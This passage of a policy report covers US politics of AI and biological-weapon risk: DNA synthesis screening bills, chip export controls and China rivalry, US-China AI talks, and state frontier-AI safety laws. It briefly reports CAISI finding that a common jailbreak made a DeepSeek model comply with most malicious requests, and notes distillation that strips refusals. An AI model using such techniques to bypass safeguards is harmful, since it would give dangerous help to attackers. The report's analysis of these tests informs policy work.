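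The bill had more supporters outside Congress than inside it. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton listed among them the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created. The bill's lead sponsor was a senior Republican, but ARI (2026) traces it to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, an earlier proposal from two Democrats, Eshoo and Markey.

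A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) labels it bipartisan. The bill differs from S. 3741, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wanted the sponsors to reconcile the two and combine their strengths. The organisation also wanted the final law to cover sellers with foreign customers. S. 3741 as introduced would not cover an American company that sold only abroad.

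Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. There is no sign that the sponsors had got S. 3741 into the annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass smaller security measures. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was already aiming to get legislation enacted early in the next Congress.

A much weaker screening bill got further. Representatives Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2025. It would support technical standards and best practices for screening. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, says the bill strengthens biosecurity "without regulation" because the standards would be voluntary. BillTrack50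 shows that it passed from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026. McCormick had also signed the April 2024 letter, so some members may well support both voluntary standards and firmer rules. Still, the full House approved only the bill that would not require sellers to change their practices.

### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, almost 70 people called on legislators to make screening compulsory, according to GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Two think tanks organised the letter: the Foundation for American Innovation, which Fortune (2026) describes as conservative-leaning, and the Institute for Progress, which it describes as nonpartisan.

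The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text and the full list of signatories. They included Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who is sceptical of many claims about AI, also signed, as did Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, and Gerald Parker, who had led biosecurity work on Trump's National Security Council.

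The letter's signatories agreed on screening DNA orders without settling how large the danger from AI is. The letter calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed", although it says AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. It also says that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

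The signatories asked Congress to act that session but did not name a bill. They also wanted sellers to keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. S. 3741 does not explicitly require these records, though the Commerce Department might require them in the regulations.

The AI executives who signed the letter had little to lose by asking Congress to regulate another industry, and a successful screening law might even weaken the case for regulating theirs. The signatures of people who run DNA companies are more persuasive, because their firms would have to follow the rules. Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience signed, as did Gammack.

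Those companies also have a commercial motive to support regulation. Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A law would put the same burdens on the competitor. The motive is selfish, but regulation would also serve the public, since nobody is checking the competitor's customers.

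OpenAI endorsed another set of bipartisan bills on 15 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats* names the Scale Biology Act and two bills on biological data, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. A spokesperson said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons. The report does not mention S. 3741, but this is not evidence that OpenAI opposed it, since Altman had already signed the letter supporting compulsory screening.

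### Objections to compulsory screening

Most published objections concern how to screen, and few people argue openly against screening itself. One worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to suit themselves. Hopkins lists this among the policy's main risks, together with gridlock in Congress. The endorsements of S. 3741 give some grounds for the worry, because the bill's supporters include large DNA companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, and Aclid, which sells screening services. Ferguson's warning about AI safety rules that act as a "moat" could apply equally here.

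ARI replies that uniform standards would support innovation and make regulatory capture harder. That is plausible if the government sets the standard and tests everyone against it, but the fixed costs would still be a greater burden for a small company. S. 3741 offers sellers technical help on request, which may partly ease that burden.

Companies also need to know exactly what to look for. From 13 October 2026, an existing federal standard required sellers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Ram (2026) complained on 2 October, in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised before the deadline. The White House replaced the whole framework about three weeks after the deadline. A company that wanted to comply would have had trouble planning for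 either set of rules.

Gammack supports the bill but raises the hardest objection, which is that comparing orders with known pathogens works less well if AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. AI could also help someone divide a design into pieces that each look harmless. Better screening software and shared detection of split orders may catch some of these orders, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences. But if the software falls behind, screening alone will not be enough, and Congress will have a stronger reason to consider safeguards on the AI models that produce the designs.

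## Competition with China as an argument for and against safeguards

American politicians have used rivalry with China to argue both for and against government control over AI. Some want Washington to keep advanced chips from China, examine Chinese AI models and protect American biotechnology. Others want it to leave American developers alone, arguing that China would gain from any delay, and would object even to a rule meant to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

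### Two conclusions from the same rivalry

In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued for restricting China's access to chips: "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China." She also wanted every exported chip tagged so that officials could tell which country it went to, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Frontier models need many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so the United States can slow Chinese developers by restricting the supply. Such controls cost exporters money but don't restrict what American AI developers build or release.

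The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, makes a similar case about biology. Its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, told Axios that if the United States did not invest, China would become "the indisputable leader in the sector".

The Trump administration has more often used China to argue against rules at home. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" (FedScoop, *Trump AI plan and orders aim to deregulate, police bias and compete*, 2025). The Action Plan says that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep the country's lead (copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China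 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a better argument in May 2026, when he said that China was willing to discuss AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026). He wanted to build American practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world", AsiaOne reported in *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. On this view, the American lead is itself a safeguard. If rules slowed only American companies, people everywhere might switch to Chinese models, and Washington would have no say over what information about pathogens those models provide.

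The strength of Bessent's argument depends on how long a rule would delay a model. If a licensing system held up every release for a year, the United States could well lose its lead. A biological test run while a company is still developing a model might delay it by a few weeks or not at all. Bessent's argument also assumes that China would race ahead without restraint, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment who said Beijing has worried that the United States regulates its most advanced models too little. But China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, a September 2026 agreement among G20 countries that discourages rules specific to AI.

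The two conclusions are compatible, and the Action Plan combines them by calling for deregulation at home and scrutiny of Chinese models. Romney's Preserving American Dominance in AI Act also invoked the rivalry with China, but it proposed compulsory tests for American companies.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required exporters to get a licence, and officials were to refuse most applications by default. The bureau's stated reasons included China's development of weapons of mass destruction, other military uses, and human rights abuses.

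The bureau was concerned about nuclear weapons and advanced missiles. Fast computers can model nuclear explosions and simulate a missile's flight, and the bureau cited an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Its explanation of the rule mentions biological weapons only in a list of activities that an earlier law required the government to control. The rule also contains "anti-terrorism" controls on chips, but these cover shipments to Iran, Syria and North Korea. They are aimed at governments and would do nothing to stop an individual with a laptop from planning an attack.

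Limiting chips is a weak way to control biological AI. Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H200 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a hundred of them at full speed would reach the threshold in about twelve days. A smuggler could supply a hundred chips much more easily than the tens of thousands that a frontier model needs. The controls are therefore better suited to slowing China's development of general-purpose models than to preventing the development of specialised biological ones.

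In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

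Supporters of the sales also cite competition with China. They argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will buy less from Chinese chipmakers, which would otherwise grow into rivals of Nvidia. That may be true, but it's hard to reconcile with the 2022 rule, which treated China's use of such chips as the danger.

Many members of Congress preferred the stricter policy. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to give American buyers first claim on AI chips through the Gain AI Act. Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying campaign that got the act removed from the annual defence bill. Legislators tried again in July 2026 with three new measures, which Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

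| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation after the H200, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips after export |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls abroad if talks fail |

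By 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three measures into the defence bill, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Warren backed all three, and she and Banks sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supported the language on remote access. The party leaders in the House, Republican Mike Johnson and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted chip limits in the final bill. The measures were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

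Negotiators had softened some provisions. Lau and colleagues described a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, but Eastland reported a few days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. An earlier draft of the Match Act would have forbidden foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, whereas under the softened terms they would need permission.

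The timing had little to do with biology. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think national security or company secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. The affair made it harder to defend Nvidia in Washington, but the push for chip limits had begun months earlier.

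### What testers have learned about Chinese models

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download and run on their own machines. The following month, Amodei said on the *ChinaTalk* podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would produce hard-to-find information useful for biological weapons. He said the model had no safeguards against giving out such information. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet, but thought later ones might be.

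This is the most direct link anyone has drawn between Chinese AI and bioterrorism, but it is hard to check because Amodei didn't say which model Anthropic had tested or publish the results. DeepSeek also competes with Anthropic, and Amodei supported chip controls. Still, his admission that the models were not yet dangerous makes his account more credible, because it weakened his own case.

The Action Plan gave CAISI a more political job, which was to study Chinese frontier models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, was much broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, covering their ability, cost and security as well as their treatment of political subjects.

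CAISI found that, with a common jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This supports Amodei's complaint that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. But CAISI did not compare the model's help with what someone trying to make a biological weapon could have found elsewhere, so the result doesn't show how much uplift the model would give them.

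Even a poor result would have little practical effect, because the US government can keep a Chinese model off its own computers but cannot recall copies already downloaded around the world.

Chinese developers may also be able to copy much of what American models can do and leave out their refusals. In June 2026 Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using the output of Anthropic's Fable model to help build its own K3, Chen reported. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. If the accusation is right, safeguards on American models would protect people less, although a model that never revealed dangerous biology would give other developers less of it to copy.

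### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) treats competition with China and biosecurity as one subject. Congress created it with twelve commissioners from both chambers, industry, academia and government, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Applauds Bipartisan “Driving U.S. Innovation* (2024). Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became its chairman. The other legislators were Alex Padilla and Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican.

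The commission's final report, published in April 2025, warned that China had treated biotechnology as a national priority for twenty years and that the United States had about three years to respond or might never catch up. It recommended at least $15 billion over five years for various agencies and at least $5 billion for what it called "grand research challenges", according to Axios. The government would use this money partly to attract private investment.

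Safety was a smaller part of the programme. The commission wanted a new body in the Commerce Department to carry out safety evaluations, set common practices and fund research on making biotechnology safer by design. It had already published papers on the biosecurity risks of AI, and it later supported S. 3741, the bill to make synthesis screening compulsory.

Tying biosafety to competition with China has political advantages. A senator who would never vote for a stand-alone biosafety agency may accept one as part of a plan to beat China, much as the laboratory register of 2002 passed as part of a popular spending bill. Biotechnology companies also get money and better data along with new rules.

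The two aims can conflict, however. Young and Padilla wanted the Energy Department to build a "Web of Biological Data", a secure portal where researchers could get high-quality data for training AI. Better data should help scientists design medicines, but it might also help a model design a more dangerous virus. OpenAI endorsed the resulting bill as a defence against biological weapons, but its value as a defence will depend on who can use the portal and which data officials keep out of it. Young's three-year deadline gives the government a reason to open the portal quickly, though taking longer to check the data would be better for biosecurity.

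### A rival government and a lone attacker

Keeping AI from China would not stop terrorists from subscribing to an American model or downloading one. The Action Plan encourages American companies to release models that anyone can download and modify, partly so that American technology becomes the world standard. A company that does so may help the United States compete with China while giving would-be attackers a model whose safeguards they can remove.

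Terrorists and governments also need different things from AI. A government already has trained biologists and laboratories, so a chatbot's explanation of a procedure adds little to what its scientists know. The bioterrorism argument is about people who lack them. And governments have more to fear from using a contagious weapon, since they can expect retaliation and the disease may spread back into their own country.

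A pandemic that began in either country would probably reach the other within weeks, so the Chinese government has its own interest in stopping biological terrorism. COVID-19 showed how much the rest of the world depends on early, honest information from the place where an outbreak starts. The screening rules in S. 3741 would cover a Chinese company that sold synthetic DNA to Americans, but not one that sold it to a customer in a third country. Only Beijing could close that gap, and Washington's decision to cut off its chips is unlikely to persuade it to do so.

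### The dialogue with Beijing

In May 2024, under Biden, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military uses, and the delegations were badly matched because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

Two years later, at a summit in Beijing, the Trump administration began with terrorism and crime. Bessent said the two countries would agree on practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) also reported that both governments worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. This was the closest the two countries came to the bioterrorism argument, though the immediate worry was that criminals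 would use Anthropic's Mythos model to break into banks.

By September the American agenda was mostly about cyberattacks and the copying of American models. Chen, who described the plans for Reuters, did not mention biology. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials also kept chip controls out of the talks.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, with a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. An AI-assisted outbreak would be a hard case because officials might take weeks to find out that an attack had happened and longer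 to learn that AI had played a part.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could be the most useful part of the dialogue for biosecurity, because each side could learn how the other checks models for dangerous biological knowledge without either having to hand over a model. But a good biological test shows which steps in making a weapon are hard, so both governments may be reluctant to share much detail.

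At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

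### Which measures the China argument helped and blocked

The China argument helped chip controls more than any other safeguard. The controls survived a change of president, though weakened, and by December 2026 leaders of both parties were ready to tighten them despite Nvidia's long-standing objections. Synthesis screening also had support from both parties, but no bill to make it mandatory got nearly as far. This may be because nobody in Congress wants to defend sales to the Chinese military, while a senator can praise screening and still give it low priority.

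The argument also helped to justify testing Chinese models and spending more on biotechnology. Neither requires much of an American AI company.

Competition with China worked as an argument against rules on American developers. In September 2026, when some people in the industry were asking to slow down, the administration flatly refused and cited the race with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. The China argument alone may not have prevented compulsory biological testing. The administration also objected that regulation might favour large companies or lead to censorship, so it would probably have resisted a testing requirement even if China had no AI industry.

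The argument against regulation did not always protect American companies, either. In 2026 the administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Disabling the models was a heavier demand than any biological test, and the administration made it during the same race with China that it cited against regulation.

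## State laws on catastrophic AI risk

While the federal government relied on voluntary agreements with AI developers, three states imposed legal duties on them: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws concern catastrophes, including those in which an AI model helps someone make a CBRN weapon. Defining harm this way does not seem to have been enough to win over both parties, since Republicans voted differently across the three states. Most Republicans in California's Assembly voted against their state's law or did not vote, while most in Illinois's legislature and New York's Senate supported stronger bills.

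### What the bills covered and required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the earliest of these bills, California's SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill also included a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

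Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their recommendations. It was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to that office, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The bill gives legal protection to employees who report dangers. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped that requirement.

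The table compares these bills with New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a Utah bill that failed. The New York entry describes the text the legislature passed in June 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had it changed.

| Bill | Catastrophic harm | Most demanding duty | Final votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties from CBRN weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or crimes by an AI system; comparable harms | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Veto, September 2024 |
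| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or a model evading control | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Law, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from CBRN weapons or crimes by an AI system | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 | Law in weaker form, December 2025 |
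| Illinois SB 315 | Severe or catastrophic risks, largely on the California and New York model | Pay for an independent audit every year | House 110–0, Senate 52–5 | Law, July 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Publish safety and child protection plans and follow them | No final vote | Died, March 2026 |

Biological weapons are only one of several dangers covered by these definitions. SB 53 and the Utah bill also cover loss of control, which the mandatory tests in Romney's Senate bill do not.

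The California and Utah definitions also contain a version of uplift. They exclude information that anyone could find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Because the comparison leaves out other AI models, the baseline does not rise as those models improve, unlike the one in Romney's bill.

### Two bills in California

SB 1047 met more opposition as it moved through the legislature, even though Wiener softened it. Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that the Senate first voted 32–1 for the bill in May 2024. In August Wiener removed a proposed state office for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, yet the Senate's final vote was 30–9. The chamber had nine Republicans by then, so the result looks like a party-line vote, though the totals alone can't prove it. The bill's definition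 of harm hardly changed over the summer, so it doesn't explain the lost support.

Democrats did more damage to SB 1047. At least 14 of the Assembly's 62 Democrats did not vote for it. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, who had sponsored the House bill on AI and biosecurity a year earlier. Zoe Lofgren, another of the eight, had complained to Wiener that SB 1047 concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Limiting a bill to catastrophes may reassure some Republicans, but it can also lose Democratic support.

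Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because of which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). He argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a large one. This is a strong objection in biology, and Biden's 2023 order had addressed it by setting a lower threshold for biological models. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, has the same gap as SB 1047 because its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. Newsom seems to have been more willing to accept the gap in a less demanding law.

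The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 on 12 September 2025. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists the names without parties. Matching them to parties gives this result:

| | Yes | No | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Republicans | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Members miss votes for many reasons, but nine of 20 is a lot, and some may have disliked the bill but not wanted to oppose it openly. Even so, SB 53 was less partisan than some other bills before the Assembly that night. A few hours later, 19 Republicans voted against an elections bill and none voted for it.

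LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the state Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025 but by only 29–8 in September. The May version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added most of the rules for developers in July. The Senate had ten Republicans in September, so most of the eight opponents were probably Republicans who had accepted the bill before it imposed many requirements on AI companies.

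### Stronger bills in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill received 58 votes in the Senate, where only 41 of the 63 members were Democrats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republicans voted for it. By the same reasoning, at least 16 of the 47 Republicans in the Assembly supported it. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In California, most Republican legislators declined to support much weaker requirements.

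As in California, a governor from the sponsors' own party weakened the bill. Hochul signed it in December 2025 after its Democratic sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois then added a requirement that, from January 2028, large developers have an independent auditor check their safety practices every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the country's first requirement for outside safety audits of frontier models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

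SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported. Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Republican senators voted for it. Republican senators, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency had raised concerns earlier. The sponsors responded by specifying who could conduct an audit, what it should cover and how it would protect company secrets, according to the Daily Herald. Another amendment clarified that private citizens could not sue. Some Republicans evidently had doubts about the audits, and the sponsors resolved enough of them to win broad support without changing the bill's subject.

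These votes are good evidence that Republicans will sometimes support binding rules on AI developers, but weaker evidence that concern about CBRN weapons persuaded them, because California Republicans responded so differently to nearly the same definition. Local circumstances may matter more, since many of the companies that would bear the costs are in California. Democrats also controlled all three legislatures and could have passed the bills alone, so a Republican could take credit for supporting AI safety without being responsible for the result.

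### A Republican bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked in technology sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Republicans control Utah's legislature, so their votes would have decided whether the bill passed. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely followed California's but was slightly broader. California's law refers to "expert-level" assistance with a CBRN weapon, while Fiefia's bill covered any assistance that the public could not already find elsewhere.

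The text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) put most of the duties on developers that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they used outside assessors, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new model
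- report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and tell the police or another safety agency within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger
- send the office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Breaking the rules could have cost a company $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But the state could not have blocked a model, and developers could have removed details from their published plans to protect trade secrets or national security.

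Unlike SB 53, Fiefia's HB 286 would also have required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. He made children central to his case for the bill, saying of HB 286 and a second bill on chatbots that "AI is already shaping kids' lives", as KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reported. The Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a summary from the state's parent-teacher association, likewise explains the bill in terms of what chatbots might tell young people. TechBuzz News (2026) presented the bill as an extension of Utah's laws on social media.

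A House committee approved HB 286 without opposition in late January. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

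Legislative trackers suggest that the bill may never have reached the Senate. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House put the bill on hold on 5 February, a week before the White House letter, and lists no vote of the full House up to then. Utah PTA gives the bill's last status as "House/ filed", on 6 March. KSL reported that some of the state's own AI policy experts had also warned that the bill might slow progress and bring a conflict with the Trump administration. The letter probably made a revival much harder, but it may not have been the only reason the bill failed.

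Fiefia's primary win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI safety and still win a primary easily. On 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he won the Senate seat in November. Many things affect primaries, so the result does not show that Republican voters wanted HB 286. *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, an announcement published by Utah Policy, claimed that 90% of Utah voters supported the bill, but that figure came from the bill's sponsor and may not be reliable.

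### The moratorium and the Senate's 99–1 vote

The White House had been trying to limit state AI laws since the previous year. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state rules specific to AI. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden AI companies, especially small ones, and help China.

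Many of the objectors were Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, saying that states needed to be able to protect their residents. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known it contained the moratorium, which she called a violation of states' rights. Forty attorneys general from both parties defended state laws against sexual deepfakes, deceptive political material and scam calls.

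Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had asked Amodei about musicians' voices in 2023, had a law in her own state to protect, which gave performers rights against AI imitations of them. She and Cruz negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with exceptions for laws on children's safety and people's names, voices and likenesses. But a state law would have lost its exception if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later. She said the moratorium could let technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives.

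Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because Cruz and others who had supported the moratorium voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed.

Biological risk was at most a minor part of this argument. Amodei also opposed the moratorium, and he wrote about dangerous behaviour by advanced models. But Blackburn negotiated exceptions for the laws she needed to protect, and these did not include laws on mass-casualty weapons. Senators had ample reason to vote with her even if they had never thought about AI and pathogens.

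### The order of December 2025

The administration kept up its pressure on the states three weeks after the Senate vote, when its AI Action Plan proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* warned that the proposal might alienate Republicans who value state autonomy, but praised the plan for taking biological and chemical threats seriously.

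On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some broadband money. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

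The draft law was supposed to leave alone state protections for children and a few other subjects, such as states' own use of AI, but the exceptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk. The order's main example of a bad state law was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. The order did not mention biological weapons, so it neither disputed the danger nor treated it as a reason to let states act.

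Child safety therefore influenced both sides of the dispute more than biological weapons did. Fiefia cited it to promote his bill, Blackburn cited it to defend state laws, and Trump made an exception for it. This may be because parents can see what chatbots do to their own children, whereas a biological attack using AI is still only a prediction.

### The danger and the right to regulate it

The Trump administration opposed HB 286, but it had accepted in its own Action Plan that AI could help people make pathogens. It disagreed with Fiefia about whether a state should require companies to address that danger. Some of that disagreement is about federalism. In June 2026 Fiefia joined 202 other state legislators, from 42 states in all, in a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House draft bill. He also leads a national group on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont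 Democrat.

Politicians in both parties have supported the idea of a single set of rules. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, a Democrat, signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In California, SB 53 forbids cities and counties to make their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Wiener therefore accepted, within California, much the same argument against a patchwork of rules that Trump makes about the country.

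The administration resisted the duties Fiefia proposed, as well as objecting to states acting separately. It could have asked Congress to impose those duties nationally, but Trump's December order asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in 2026 he settled for a voluntary accord with the largest companies.

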